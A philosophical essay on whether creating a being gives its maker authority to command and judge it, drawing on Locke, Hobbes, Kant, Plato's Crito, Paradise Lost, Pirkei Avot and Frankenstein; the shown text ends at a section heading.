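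A larger difficulty is that giving a being its nature may not settle how anyone ought to treat it. A creator who likes hunting might make a race of people to hunt, and make them quick and easily frightened so that the chase will be good. A philosopher among them might study their nature and correctly work out what they are for, but it wouldn't follow that they do wrong by hiding. Locke would answer that an infinitely wise creator wouldn't make people for such a purpose, and perhaps he wouldn't. In that case people should respect the creator's purposes because they are wise, and a creator with foolish purposes would have no such claim on them.

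Locke's account of why morality binds anyone has a similar gap. Franklin-Hall explains that, for Locke, a law binds people only if it comes from a superior with both the power and the authority to enforce it. Either God has this authority because he made people, which assumes Locke's first premise that makers may rule what they make, or he has it for some other reason, in which case making isn't its source.

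### Without Locke's theology

Readers who don't believe in Locke's God can't accept his claim that God owns people, or his explanation of why people may use animals but not each other, which relies on the creator's purposes. It is also harder for them to appeal to the potential of infants, because for Locke it mattered as evidence of what God wants. Franklin-Hall says it is unsettled whether potential can count without that background. These readers also can't argue, as Locke did, that a mother's milk and a parent's affection show whom God has put in charge of the child. They can still hold that parental authority exists for the child's good, and that parents who give up caring for a child lose that authority, but they need their own reasons for this view.

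They can still say that nobody may own a person, because persons can run their own lives. This is a good reason, and it protects children at least as well as Locke's does once they are old enough to have that ability. But it does not depend on rank, so if being able to run his own life prevents a person's father from owning him, it ought to prevent God from owning him too.

A theist could reply, as Locke believed, that human freedom is only freedom from other human beings. This view is consistent, but it means that God is entitled to own people because he is so far above them. The theist would still need to show that God is above them because he made them, since an angel who had made nobody would also outrank humans.

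### Owning and commanding

The philosopher of religion C. Stephen Evans discusses a modern argument that people ought to obey God because he owns them. According to this argument, everything belongs to God because he made it, and owners may decide what happens to their property. The philosopher C. Stephen Layman objects that owning a thing bars other people from using it but doesn't by itself oblige the thing to obey its owner.

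Locke had noticed a similar gap in another of Filmer's arguments, that Adam ruled everybody because God had given him the earth. Locke asks how owning land, even all of it, could give a man authority over other people. His best answer is that the owner could let them starve unless they obeyed. He replies that people in desperate need have a right to what others can spare. And if a starving man agreed to obey in return for bread, the owner's authority would come from the agreement. Otherwise, Locke says, being able to swim would be as good a title to rule as owning land, because a swimmer could refuse to save a drowning man who wouldn't submit to him.

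Locke also thinks that property is for the benefit of the owner, who may even destroy what he owns by using it, while government is for the good of the governed. If that difference also holds for God, proving that he owns people proves that he may use them for his own purposes, which isn't what most defenders of divine authority hoped to show.

Layman's objection is surprisingly hard to test on examples. If a woman owns a horse, her neighbour must ask before riding it and the horse has no duty to do anything, but this proves little because horses never have duties. The only human examples of owned beings that do have duties are slaves, and hardly anyone now thinks slaves were morally bound to obey their masters. A defender of the property argument can fairly reply that this is because no human being could rightfully own another, but then there is no uncontroversial case in which owning someone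 gives him a duty to obey.

I think the best defence of the argument relies on the ordinary duty not to use other people's things without permission. If God owns a woman's arms, she needs his permission to use them, just as a neighbour needs her permission to borrow her ladder. So she mustn't open a sluice with them if God forbids it. Layman's objection doesn't affect this defence, because her duty is the same one that everybody has about other people's property.

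This gives God a veto but not a power to command. The owner of a ladder may forbid a neighbour to climb it, but she can't require him to. God's ownership of the woman's arms therefore doesn't explain why she must spend the morning chopping wood if he tells her to. He could forbid her to use them for anything else, but she could still leave them idle. If keeping them idle also counts as using them, he can forbid that too, and the veto becomes a command. A borrower who dislikes the terms can return the ladder, but Locke doesn't allow people to escape God's terms by killing themselves.

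Locke also says that people own their own persons, and readers have long wondered how this fits with his claim that God owns people. Olsthoorn (2020) answers in *Self-Ownership and Despotism* that God owns people's lives, while people begin as the sole owners of their persons. If that is right, anyone who uses Locke to argue that God has the right to direct people's actions must also show that owning a person's life means owning what that person does with it.

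### Can an owner blame what he owns?

If the property argument did establish a duty to obey God, he could complain when people disobeyed him. Ownership alone gives him much less basis for complaint. Owning a dog doesn't entitle a man to blame it when it tramples a neighbour's vegetables. If anything, it is a reason for the neighbour to ask him to pay for the damage. If the agent that opened the sluice belonged to its maker as a dog belongs to its owner, the neighbour might complain to the maker rather than the agent.

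An owner has a complaint against anyone who damages his property. On Locke's view, God owns both the agent and the neighbour, so whoever injures the neighbour damages God's property. Franklin-Hall notes that, for Locke, people ultimately owe to God all the duties they owe to each other. That would explain how flooding a neighbour's field could wrong the maker, which the fact of making alone left unclear.

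But then God may complain because he owns the victim, whether or not he made or owns the wrongdoer. A human who built the agent but has no claim on the neighbour or the field would have no more grounds for complaint than the stranger does. This is also a strange account of why hurting people is wrong, since it treats the neighbour's injury as damage to someone else's property. However, Locke also gives the injured person a separate claim to compensation.

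On this account, God also owns both parties to the dispute. A farmer whose goat has eaten his cabbages has suffered a loss, but he can blame nobody except perhaps whoever left the gate open. If the goat could reason and had known it was doing wrong, the farmer could blame it, and so could anyone else whose cabbages it had eaten, regardless of who owned it.

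## Gratitude for having been made

An owner need not have done any good to what he owns. A benefactor has, and most people think that someone who accepts a large benefit owes something for it. On this view, God may command and judge people because he gave them their existence and everything else they have. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Existence is a great benefit, and a maker gives it to whomever he makes.
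2. Anyone who receives a great benefit owes the giver gratitude.
3. The proper way to show gratitude to a maker is to obey him, and to accept his judgement after disobeying.
4. So people owe their maker obedience, and must accept his judgement.

Thomas Hobbes rejected the argument from gratitude and relied on God's power instead. But the gratitude argument avoids one problem with the argument from the potter, because only a being with interests can receive a benefit.

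### Socrates and the Laws

An early version of this argument appears in *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from Plato's dialogue *Crito*. Socrates is in an Athenian prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito has offered to get him out. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing with him. They say that they brought him into existence, since his father married his mother with their help, and that they had him educated by ordering his father to train him in music and gymnastics. They conclude that he is their child and slave, and no more their equal than he is his father's. He would have no right to hit back if his father hit him, they say, and he must likewise put up with flogging or prison in silence unless he can persuade the city that it is wrong.

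Socrates considers replying that the sentence is unjust. The Laws don't deny it. They think he must submit anyway.

In Plato's Crito, the Laws of Athens had only a small part in Socrates' birth. They regulated his parents' marriage, and whoever arranged the match did about as much. His education is a better reason for gratitude. But even a son who owes his father a great deal, and shouldn't hit him back, may be free to walk away, and Socrates would only be walking away. The Laws answer that his escape would do them violence, because no state can survive if private citizens set its verdicts aside. That may be true, but the harm doesn't depend on Socrates owing Athens his birth, since a foreigner who escaped from the same prison would do the same damage.

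A. D. M. Walker offered a better version in *Political Obligation and the Argument from Gratitude* (1988). He argued that a grateful person has goodwill towards his benefactor and so won't act against the benefactor's interests, and that breaking the law is against the state's interests. This explains how gratitude could lead to obedience, but it is harder to apply to God, because most theists agree with al-Ghazali that nothing anyone does can harm God.

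The Laws also say that Socrates has agreed to obey. Any Athenian who dislikes the city when he grows up may take his property and go to a colony, and a man who stays has accepted the city's terms. Socrates has hardly left Athens except on military service. He had his children there, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty. The Laws conclude that escaping would wrong them in three ways, as his parents, his educators and parties to an agreement.

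The permission to emigrate is a problem for the argument from gratitude. A man who moves to a colony still owes Athens his birth and his schooling, yet the Laws no longer expect him to obey them. His duty to obey seems to depend on his having stayed. If so, the duty comes mostly from the agreement he made by staying, and people have no equivalent agreement with God because they can't move to a place he doesn't govern.

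### God as a benefactor

Richard Swinburne, an English philosopher of religion, argues in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977) that people have duties to God as their creator and benefactor. He thinks children ought, within limits, to obey their parents because their parents feed and look after them. A parent's instruction can even make something a duty that was optional before. Swinburne thinks people have a greater duty to obey God, who does much more for them than their parents do, since the parents and the food also depend on him. In *Responsibility and Atonement* (1989), he adds that people owe it to God to live good lives, so anyone who wrongs a neighbour also fails God.

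This gives the maker of the agent at the sluice a complaint of his own. On Locke's account, the agent damaged something that belonged to God, while on Swinburne's it misused a gift, which seems a more natural thing for a maker to mind. Suppose a woman pays for her nephew to train as a pharmacist and he uses what he learned to poison a customer. She can complain, as a stranger can't, that this is not what she paid for. But the customer's complaint is far more serious, and it isn't clear that the aunt's entitles her to do more than tell her nephew what she thinks and stop sending money.

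The comparison with parents also has a weakness. A man of forty has received more from his mother than he had at six, and may owe her more gratitude, but he no longer has a duty to obey her. If that duty came from what he owed her, it should have grown as he received more. This supports Grotius's view that gratitude can outlast the duty to obey.

C. Stephen Evans's version relies on the size of the debt. As Hadsell reports it, children owe their parents gratitude for the goods their parents gave them, and people owe God an infinite debt because every good they have comes from him. But a person's goods could all come from one source without being infinitely many. If the debt were infinite, no amount of obedience could repay it, and the debtor would still need to know why he owes obedience rather than thanks or love.

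### The card collection

The philosopher Mark Murphy has a more basic objection, which Hadsell endorses. Suppose a friend saves a man's life, and he owes her so much that he perhaps ought to give her his baseball card collection. He would be ungrateful to keep the cards, but they are his until he hands them over, so she would be stealing if she took them from his house.

In the same way, a person who owes God gratitude may have a strong reason to submit to his authority, but it doesn't follow that she is already under it. Hadsell points out that on this account God's authority over people would depend on whether they chose to submit. A rebel who never submitted would be ungrateful, but she wouldn't be disobeying anyone with a right to her obedience. The account therefore doesn't help show that God may judge rebels.

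Swinburne could reply that gratitude sometimes lets a benefactor's words create a duty, even if the beneficiary has handed nothing over. If the friend asks the man for a lift to the hospital, he ought to drive her, though he had no such duty before she asked. God's command might create a duty in the same way.

The reply has some force, but the man's duty in the example comes from his friend's need for a lift. If her sister had told him about it because the friend was too shy to ask, he would have had the same duty. So the friend is mostly giving him information about how to help her, not exercising practical authority over him. God, who needs nothing, can't be giving people that sort of information, though he might tell them what would please him. And if the man refuses, the friend may be hurt and think less of him, but she can't fine him or lock him up.

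Some philosophers doubt that the maker has a right even to thanks. William Bell and Graham Renz, whom Hadsell discusses, think that making great sacrifices for someone doesn't give a person a right to an expression of gratitude. Ingratitude may show that someone is a bad person without violating anybody's rights. They may be correct about rights, but a woman who drags a driver out of a burning car and gets no thanks can resent it in a way that onlookers can't. So gratitude may well give a benefactor special standing to blame someone for ingratitude. To have the same standing to blame the being she made for flooding a field, the maker needs Swinburne's further claim that the flood misused her gift.

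A maker could enforce repayment for the life he gave only if it were a loan, and a loan requires the borrower to agree to its terms. Nobody could have agreed before existing. If life is instead a gift, its maker may hope for something in return but can't demand it.

### Whether life is a benefit

So far the argument has assumed that being made is good for the person made. Normally a benefit leaves someone better off than he would have been without it, but a person who never existed wouldn't have been badly off. The English philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that causing someone to exist can be good for him even though the alternative wouldn't have been worse for him. That seems reasonable for a happy life. By the same reasoning, causing someone to exist can be bad for him if his life is wretched. Job, at his lowest, curses the day he was born. If God's right to judge rested on gratitude,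 it would be weakest over the people with the most miserable lives, and few theists believe that.

Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher, argues that creating someone raises a moral problem even if their life is good. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable. He can't visit them or send them a message, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad, on the whole, to have the gold, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him.

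Her explanation depends on the difference between preventing harm and giving a benefit. A rescuer who finds someone unconscious may break his arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse, but not to give him a better memory, even if he would enjoy having one. Making a child is like dropping the gold, because a child who is never made doesn't suffer from the lack of a life. Yet everyone who lives will suffer pain and loss, will die, and can't escape life without great hardship. Shiffrin concludes that parents impose serious burdens on their children without their consent and may be accountable to them for it, though not that people should stop having children. Kant had already argued that parents owe a child something because they bring it into the world without its consent.

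If Shiffrin is right, people could owe their makers thanks and still have a claim against them. The islander might thank the rich man for the gold and also ask him to pay the doctor's bill. He would not expect that accepting the gold obliged him to obey the rich man.

Shiffrin also counts moral agency among the burdens, since people must face hard choices and carry out demanding duties. Moral agency also makes them liable to blame and punishment. So a maker who expects people to accept his judgement in return for their lives is asking them to thank him by bearing one of the burdens he imposed.

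The usual reply is that before a child exists, there is no one to ask and no one to injure. The islander already existed, with an unbroken arm, and the rich man would have asked him if he could. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser describes Parfit's related argument that a choice does not harm someone, in the sense that matters morally, if his life is worth living and he wouldn't have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* considers a person whom nobody could have brought into a better existence. Many people would find it plausible that bringing her into existence did her no wrong.

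An act can still wrong someone who didn't exist when it was done, though. A man who buries a bomb with a 150-year fuse wrongs the people it kills, even if none of them were alive when he buried it. They would have existed without the bomb, and Parfit's argument applies only to complaints about conditions without which the person wouldn't have existed. A mother can sometimes say that her child couldn't have existed without an inherited disease. It is harder for God to say something similar, because an all-powerful creator could presumably have made the same person and given her an easier life.

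The reply is also a problem for the argument from gratitude. If nobody existed to have life imposed on them, nobody existed to receive it as a gift either. A defender can say that the gift of life is unusual because it creates its own recipient, but then an imposition can create its own victim in the same way.

### Adam's complaint

John Milton gave the best-known statement of this grievance to Adam in *Paradise Lost*. God made Adam, put him in a garden and forbade him one fruit, which he ate. According to Representative Poetry Online's notes to the poem, Milton's God foresaw this but left Adam's will free, so the fault is Adam's own. In Book X, Adam at first admits that he deserves his misery, but then he thinks of all the descendants who will curse him, and he reproaches God: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me Man?"

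Adam argues that since he never agreed to exist, it would be fair for God to turn him back into dust. He is willing to return everything he received, because the terms for keeping it were too hard. He accepts the loss of paradise as sufficient punishment, but can't understand why God should add endless suffering.

Adam then answers himself that it is too late to object to the terms. He should have refused them when God proposed them, he says, and he can't enjoy the good and then quibble about the conditions. This is an argument from agreement, like the one the Laws use on Socrates, and it has a similar weakness. God proposed the terms only after making Adam, who had nowhere else to live. If refusing meant returning to dust, he had to choose between accepting and dying. The argument doesn't apply to his descendants, who never had the choice.

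Adam next imagines a disobedient son who, when scolded, retorts that he never asked to be born. Adam wouldn't accept that excuse, and he is surely right, because a boy who has hit his sister is no less guilty for not having asked to be born. But anyone could tell the boy so, including a neighbour. The example shows that the excuse is bad, but not that the boy's father has a special right to judge him.

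Adam thinks God's case is stronger than a father's, because fathers beget children by natural necessity and God made him by choice. Making someone on purpose may well deserve more thanks than making him by accident. It also makes the maker more responsible for the result, since Adam's God can't claim, as a couple who had a child by accident can, that he didn't plan it.

Finally, Adam says that God made him to serve God, and that any reward he had was a favour, so God may justly punish him at will. The conclusion doesn't follow. An employer who gives his staff a bonus he doesn't owe them can stop paying it, but he can't start taking money out of their wages. Because paradise was a favour, God may withdraw it, as Adam had already granted. But Adam had asked about the suffering God added, and he submits without answering that question.

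Later that night, Adam asks why God should condemn his innocent descendants for what he did. He answers himself that they won't be innocent, since only corruption can come from him, and he takes all the blame as its source. So he holds himself responsible for his descendants' character, but he doesn't ask whether his maker bears any responsibility for Adam's own.

None of these arguments brings Adam to repent. He despairs and calls for death. His mood changes after he and Eve make peace and he remembers that God listened without anger while judging them. They had expected to die at once, but God sentenced Eve to pain in childbirth and Adam to work for his bread, and Adam now thinks work is better than idleness. God also made them clothes, though they hadn't asked for any. Adam decides that a judge who pitied them will listen to them again, and they go back to the place of judgement to confess.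 He is now grateful, but for kindness God showed him after he disobeyed, which someone who hadn't made him could also have shown.

### "Against your will"

In Pirkei Avot, an ancient collection of rabbinic sayings, Rabbi Elazar ha-Kappar starts from the same fact as Adam, that he did not choose to be made, but draws the opposite conclusion. In the translation in Sefaria's *English Explanation of Pirkei Avot.4.22*, he warns people not to think of the grave as a refuge. He says that God formed them against their will, that they are born, live and die against their will, and that they will also have to give an account of themselves to God against their will.

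Adam thinks that because he didn't agree to exist, God has less right to punish him. Rabbi Elazar agrees that nobody consented but thinks it makes no difference. He doesn't call life a favour or ask anyone to be grateful for it. Another rabbi in the same collection, Akabyah ben Mahalalel, tells people to remember that they came from "a putrid drop" (Sefaria's *Pirkei Avot with BJ*). He says this to keep them humble and out of sin. Both rabbis expect God to call people to account, but neither bases this on a debt for having been made.

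The medieval philosopher Maimonides noticed that Rabbi Elazar's list of things that happen against a person's will leaves out his moral choices. According to Sefaria, the things that happen against his will are natural events, such as when and into what family he is born. He can therefore affect the verdict even though he can't choose whether to face judgement.

This is a better answer to Adam than any he gives himself. To be responsible for a wrong, a person needs control over what he did, but he doesn't need to have agreed to exist or to live under moral rules. The agent at the sluice never consented to the rule against ruining other people's crops, but it still did wrong. The answer would be weaker if God had made people so that they were bound to choose badly. The answer also leaves open who may judge them.

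Kabbala Online's *You live against your will, and you will die against your will* presents a mystical tradition in which the soul exists before the body and doesn't want to enter it. The soul tends to rise like a flame, and life in a body goes against its nature. On this view, being born can literally be against your will, because someone was there who could have refused. The usual reply to Shiffrin, that a person has to exist before he can be unwilling, therefore fails. One explanation of why the soul later dies against its will is that it has spent its life purifying the body and no longer wants to leave. Like the islander with the gold, it ends up glad of something it would have turned down. That may excuse whoever sent it, but being glad afterwards doesn't mean the soul consented.

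Rabbi Elazar does say why people should expect a fair hearing. God is their designer, creator, judge, witness and complainant. Human courts try to keep the last three roles apart, because a complainant who judges his own case will probably favour himself. Rabbi Elazar answers that God forgets nothing, has no favourites and takes no bribes, "for all is His". Here people can trust God's verdict because he owns everything, so nobody can offer him anything he doesn't already have. But a judge who had made nobody would be just as hard to bribe if he wanted nothing.

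## The maker as a parent with duties

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant started from parents' duties to their children rather than from the gratitude children owe their parents. In his view, making a person gives the maker duties, and the maker has a right to direct that person only as far as those duties require.

### Kant and Locke on parents

In section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant argues that because parents bring a person into the world by their own choice and without that person's consent, they must make the child content with its situation as far as they can. He also says that they can't regard the child as their product, because nobody can manufacture a free being. So they may not destroy it as they might an object they had made, or abandon it to chance. Most contemporary philosophers also deny that children are property, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of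 Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*.

Puls, in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016), thinks Kant asks parents to compensate their child for bringing it into existence and giving it a need for happiness. That would put parents in roughly the position of Shiffrin's rich man, who broke an islander's arm and owes the islander something for it. But parents can have a duty to care for a child without having wronged it. A man who takes a guest walking in the mountains does nothing wrong, but he still shouldn't leave her halfway up if she doesn't know the way down.

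In section 29, Kant derives the parents' rights from this duty. They may manage and educate the child until it can support itself, and bring it home if it runs away. Once the child can support itself, they lose the right to command it, and they can't charge it for its upbringing. They can appeal to its gratitude, but Kant treats gratitude as a matter of virtue, not a legal debt. The Laws of Athens demanded obedience from Socrates partly because they had educated him, but on Kant's account his education would entitle them only to appeal to his gratitude.

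Locke had said something similar a century earlier. In section 58 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he derives parents' power over their children from the duty to look after them until they can reason. Franklin-Hall compares this power to a public office, which an official holds for the benefit of the people she governs. Franklin-Hall thinks Locke agreed with Pufendorf that people have a right to whatever they absolutely need to carry out their natural duties.

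In section 65, Locke says a father has power over his children only as their guardian, and that "when he quits his care of them, he loses his power over them". He thinks a foster father who takes in an abandoned baby has as much power over it as a natural father has over his own child. Locke also lets a father hand over much of his authority, for example by apprenticing his son to someone. Kant, however, says parents can't transfer their right, which makes adoption hard to explain.

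For Locke, a parent's power ends when the child can reason. But some beings might be able to reason from the start, as Adam could. In section 56, Locke says God made Adam as an adult, able from his first moment to support himself and to follow the law of reason. Adam never needed a guardian, so God's authority over him must have had another source, which for Locke was that God had made and owned him. The agent at the sluice can also reason from the start, so on Locke's account its maker has no more parental authority over it than a mother has over her grown son.

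### God as a parent

Kant was writing about human parents. He found it hard to conceive how God could create free beings at all, because everything they did would seem to follow from God's first act, though he thought the idea involved no contradiction. Hadsell applies the parental account to God directly. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who causes a person to exist has a duty to enter a close relationship with that person, unless there is a good reason not to.
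2. God causes every human being to exist.
3. So God has a duty to enter a close relationship with every human being.
4. God is holy and human beings are not, and he can have this relationship only with holy beings.
5. So God can do his duty only by making human beings holy.
6. He can make them holy only if he has the authority to give them binding commands and hold them accountable for obeying.
7. Whoever has a duty must be able to carry it out.
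8. So God has that authority.

Hadsell supports the duty of relationship with the example of a reckless driver who puts someone in hospital. A visit from the driver expresses something that a visit from a stand-in wouldn't, because the driver caused the injury. Similarly, Hadsell thinks parents who create a child that needs love and then leave it for no good reason treat the child as worth less than it is. Some theists believe God can't owe his creatures anything. Hadsell suggests that God may still owe it to himself to act lovingly, and that it would be cruel of him to make people with needs and then abandon them.

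The philosopher Anca Gheaus objects that the driver only has to make sure someone looks after the victim. Hadsell admits this is a serious problem for his account of human parents. He thinks it doesn't arise for God, who can't send anyone in his place because human beings have a longing that only God can satisfy.

Hadsell sides with philosophers who think that God would violate people's dignity or leave their characters badly formed if he made them holy all at once. On this view, God must educate them through commands, much as parents teach a child to be fair by first having it obey rules about sharing. Marilyn McCord Adams, whom Hadsell cites on the other side, thinks God would do no more wrong by overriding people's wills than a mother does when she changes a toddler's nappy against its will. If Adams is right, God can do his duty without commands, and the argument doesn't show that he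 has authority to give them.

An authority that exists for a purpose is limited by that purpose. On Hadsell's account, God's commands bind people only if the commands help to make them holy, so God has no authority to order anything vile. He could require the agent to spend a morning chopping wood only if doing so would improve the agent. But obeying orders may itself be good training, in which case this limit would allow almost any harmless order.

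### Growing up

Hadsell answers two objections from Cole Aronson about differences between God and human parents. The first is that parents' authority seems to end as their children grow up, while theists expect God's to last. Hadsell replies that a parent's task may never end. He cites Rivka Weinberg, who argues that having children exposes them to risks, which parents must keep reducing for as long as the children live. Hadsell says God's task also lasts a person's lifetime, unless people can become perfectly holy before they die.

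But Weinberg's argument is about duties. A mother may have a duty to take in her forty-year-old son when his marriage ends, even though she can no longer tell him when to go to bed. She lost that authority when he became able to run his own life, although he still had a lot to learn. If parents can have duties to adult children without authority over them, God's lifelong duty doesn't show that he has lifelong authority.

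Hadsell also points out that parents keep their authority over precocious teenagers who are as mature as many eighteen-year-olds, even if the teenagers reject their parents. But that may only be because families and courts need a fixed age, and the authority still ends when these teenagers turn eighteen. A theist would do better to say that adults understand holiness about as well as a toddler understands traffic. But then God's authority over them comes from how much more he knows, not from his having made them.

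Aronson's other objection is that God's authority is wider than a parent's. God can apparently command ritual sacrifices, which a mother can't demand of her children. Hadsell replies that God needs more authority because he has a bigger task. Parents have to feed their children and bring them up to be decent, whereas God has to make people holy. A ship's captain similarly has more authority than someone in charge of a rowing boat, so the reply is reasonable if the rest of the argument works.

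However, the reply makes the extent of God's authority depend on what his duties are, and Hadsell admits that those duties are a bit of a mystery to him. He thinks parents who could save their child from dying of cancer might have a duty to do so, but that God may have no such duty, even if he is all-powerful. Kant's principle would give God a much more demanding duty, because it requires parents to make their child content as far as they can, and God can do almost anything.

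### From a duty to a power

Hadsell infers God's authority from God's duty, using the principle that people have a duty only if they can carry it out. The same principle also implies that if God lacks the authority he would need to make people holy, he has no duty to do so.

Suppose the reckless driver owes his victim £20,000 and has no money. He could pay by emptying his sister's bank account, but his debt gives him no right to her savings. He has to pay what he can get honestly. A duty normally requires people to use the means they already have a right to use, without giving them a right to new ones.

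A defender of parental authority can fairly object that the sister gains nothing from the payment, whereas parents have power over a child for the child's own sake. But a patient also stands to gain from an operation, and a doctor still may not operate if he is awake and refuses, however much he needs it and however seriously she takes her duty to her patients. She may operate if he is unconscious, because he can't decide for himself. Parents may overrule a toddler but not a grown daughter for the same reason, and that reason would apply equally if somebody else had made the toddler.

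Hadsell imagines a rebel who wants neither holiness nor God. He replies that deep down she does want God, since God made everyone for union with him, and that God keeps the authority to try to change her even if she never repents. But even if a patient wants, deep down, to get well, he is still entitled to refuse an operation.

It is also unclear exactly what God has a duty to do. Hadsell believes that people become holy only if they cooperate freely. If so, God can't guarantee that they will become holy, and by Hadsell's own principle he has no duty to. God could still have a duty to give everyone the chance, and Hadsell sometimes describes it that way. But offering someone a chance takes much less authority. Hadsell says that a personal trainer doesn't have authority over someone just because he could transform her life. Even without authority, the trainer can offer to take her on and tell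 her what she would have to do.

Hadsell could answer that moral education is different from exercise, because nobody can learn to take duties seriously from a teacher whose orders never create duties. This reply has some merit, but he also thinks that everyone, including God, must respect others, so people have some duties before God orders anything. A boy can learn what a duty is by having to keep a promise to his sister, without his teacher inventing a new duty for him.

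### Correction and punishment

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports some kinds of judging much better than others. Locke lets parents chastise their children, but only for the children's good. In section 65 he says a mother can't enforce her rules with capital punishment, a power he reserves for magistrates.

In section 57, he also gives a reason why disciplining a small child isn't punishing it for a crime. The child can't yet know the law of reason, so it isn't under that law and can't have broken it. By the time it is fully answerable to that law, its parents' authority has ended. If a grown son does wrong, his father may punish him only as the *Second Treatise of Government* lets anybody punish an offender where there is no government. The two stages overlap somewhat, because a ten-year-old can do wrong and still need bringing up.

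Suppose a ten-year-old turns a hose on his neighbour's vegetable patch out of spite. His mother may turn off the tap, ask him why he did it and make him help with the replanting, all of which could teach him something. But suppose he is already ashamed, has apologised without prompting and has learned whatever there was to learn. If she then shuts him in his room because he deserves it, her duty to bring him up doesn't explain what gives her the right. The neighbour may still want payment for her vegetables, whether or not paying would do the boy any good.

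God is in a similar position on Hadsell's account. In a note, Hadsell says that whether God may compel people to do their duty depends on what he needs to do to make them holy. If demands and the threat of blame are enough, God doesn't need the authority to compel them. It seems to follow that this authority doesn't allow God to punish someone whom the punishment won't improve, which would rule out endless punishment in hell. A defender of such punishment might say that the threat of hell improves the living even if hell does nothing for the damned. But then God would be using the damned for other people's benefit, whereas a parent has authority over a child for the child's sake.

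### Adoptive parents

A couple who adopted a boy as a baby may send him to his room when he is nine, but his birth mother may not do so when she visits. So making a child is neither necessary nor sufficient for having parental authority over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* treats creating a child and becoming its parent as separate stages. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Hadsell cites in support of parental rights, says that the right to obedience belongs to those who "have and carry out the task" of bringing children up, which describes the adoptive parents and not the birth mother.

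Making a child could still determine who has to care for it at first. Somebody has to feed a newborn, and it is reasonable to look first to the people who caused it to need feeding. If they find it a good home, they may have done their duty. Hadsell thinks this may not be enough, because a child can reasonably feel hurt that his parents chose to live without him, even if other people love him just as well. If Hadsell is right, a child may have a complaint against his parents because they made him, but having made him still gives them no authority over him.

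The test is harder to apply to God, since Hadsell thinks only God can satisfy people's deepest need. But we can apply it by imagining that an angel made human beings with this need and then left, and that God found them. James Tyrrell, a friend of Locke's whom Franklin-Hall quotes, held that anyone who finds an abandoned child must bring it up if he can. God could bring these people up, so he would have the same task, and need the same authority, as if he had made them.

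Some Christians think of God as an adoptive father. Hadsell notes that John Calvin and others in the Reformed tradition count only God's followers as his children. On their view, God's fatherhood can't explain his right to judge everyone else.

### A maker who walked away

In *Frankenstein* (1818), Mary Shelley describes a maker who abandons what he made and then complains about how it turned out. The novel's epigraph is Adam's question to God in *Paradise Lost*, which begins "Did I request thee, Maker". Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a living being out of parts of corpses and runs away when it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family in a cottage, who drive him off when he shows himself. He reads *Paradise Lost* as a true history and notices that Adam, who was also alone, at least had his Creator's special care. The creature then murders Victor's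 young brother, William.

In *Frankenstein*, Victor threatens to kill the creature when they meet in the mountains. The creature answers, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you", and offers to leave Victor and the rest of mankind in peace. Victor agrees to hear his story. He says he felt for the first time that a creator has duties, and that he ought to make the creature happy before complaining of "his wickedness".

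Taken literally, Victor's rule is too strict, because parents can do everything right and still have an unhappy child. Kant asks them only to do what they can. But Victor didn't do that, and on Locke's account he lost any parental authority when he gave up caring for the creature. Franklin-Hall suggests that Locke would remove parents, like kings, only for a long series of abuses and not for occasional lapses. If Victor had panicked for one night and looked for the creature in the morning, he might have kept his authority. Instead he was relieved to find the creature gone, and stayed away for more than a year.

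Victor still has a duty to the creature after abandoning him, just as a father who walks out still owes his daughter support. This is another problem for the argument that a maker's duties give him authority. If the duty were enough, the father could phone after ten years away and forbid his daughter to go to a party. To have any say, he would at least have to start looking after her again, and even that might not be enough if someone else had brought her up in the meantime.

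However, Victor has lost less than the creature seems to think. He may still stop the creature from killing anyone else, as any passer-by may. He can also complain as William's brother, as he could if a stranger had built the creature. He may have lost the standing to blame the creature by helping to make him miserable, but that is a separate loss, because a stranger who had tormented the creature could lose the same standing.

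The creature's offer is also unfair to other people. He makes his duties to everyone depend on whether Victor fulfills his own. That might be reasonable if only the two of them were involved. But William hadn't made the creature or abandoned him, and the creature owed it to William not to kill him, however badly Victor had behaved.

The creature asks Victor to make him a female companion. Victor starts making one but destroys her because he fears what the pair might do. On his deathbed he says that he had a duty to make the creature happy, as far as he could, but had greater duties to his own species. An editor's note on the passage, *This was my duty*, points out that this is the only time he acknowledges the duty without prompting. Hadsell's duty of relationship has an exception for good reasons, and danger to other people is surely a good one. That danger may excuse Victor for refusing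 to make the companion, but it can't excuse him for running away on the first night, when the creature hadn't hurt anybody.

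## Power, wisdom and goodness as grounds

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that God has a right over human beings because of his power, not because he made them. The creature in Frankenstein claims authority over Victor, his maker, for much the same reason. After Victor destroys the unfinished companion he was making for the creature, the creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" He thinks he is in charge because he is stronger than Victor and can kill anyone Victor loves, though few readers agree with him.

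### Hobbes on irresistible power

In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) says that God's right to rule and punish people comes from his "Irresistible Power", not from his having created them or from any gratitude they owe him.

Hobbes's explanation begins with people who have no government. By nature, each of them has a right to everything, including a right to rule all the others. But none of them can make the others submit, since even a strong man has to sleep. They are all in danger from each other, so they find it safer to give up the right and agree on a sovereign who will protect them. Hobbes then imagines a man whom nobody could resist. This man would have no reason to join the agreement, because he could already protect himself and the others, and rule them as he saw fit. He would keep the right that everyone started with. God is in that position,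 so nobody had to give him the right to rule.

The argument is clever because it gives God only a right that everybody once had. But Hobbes thinks of a natural right as a liberty, which means only that whoever has it does no wrong by using it. Suppose two people dying of thirst find one bottle of water. Each may grab the bottle, and each may also try to stop the other from grabbing it. If God has such a right, he does people no wrong by ruling them, but it doesn't follow that they wrong him by resisting. Hobbes could reply that resisting God is pointless, but that wouldn't show that it is wrong.

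### Afflicting and punishing

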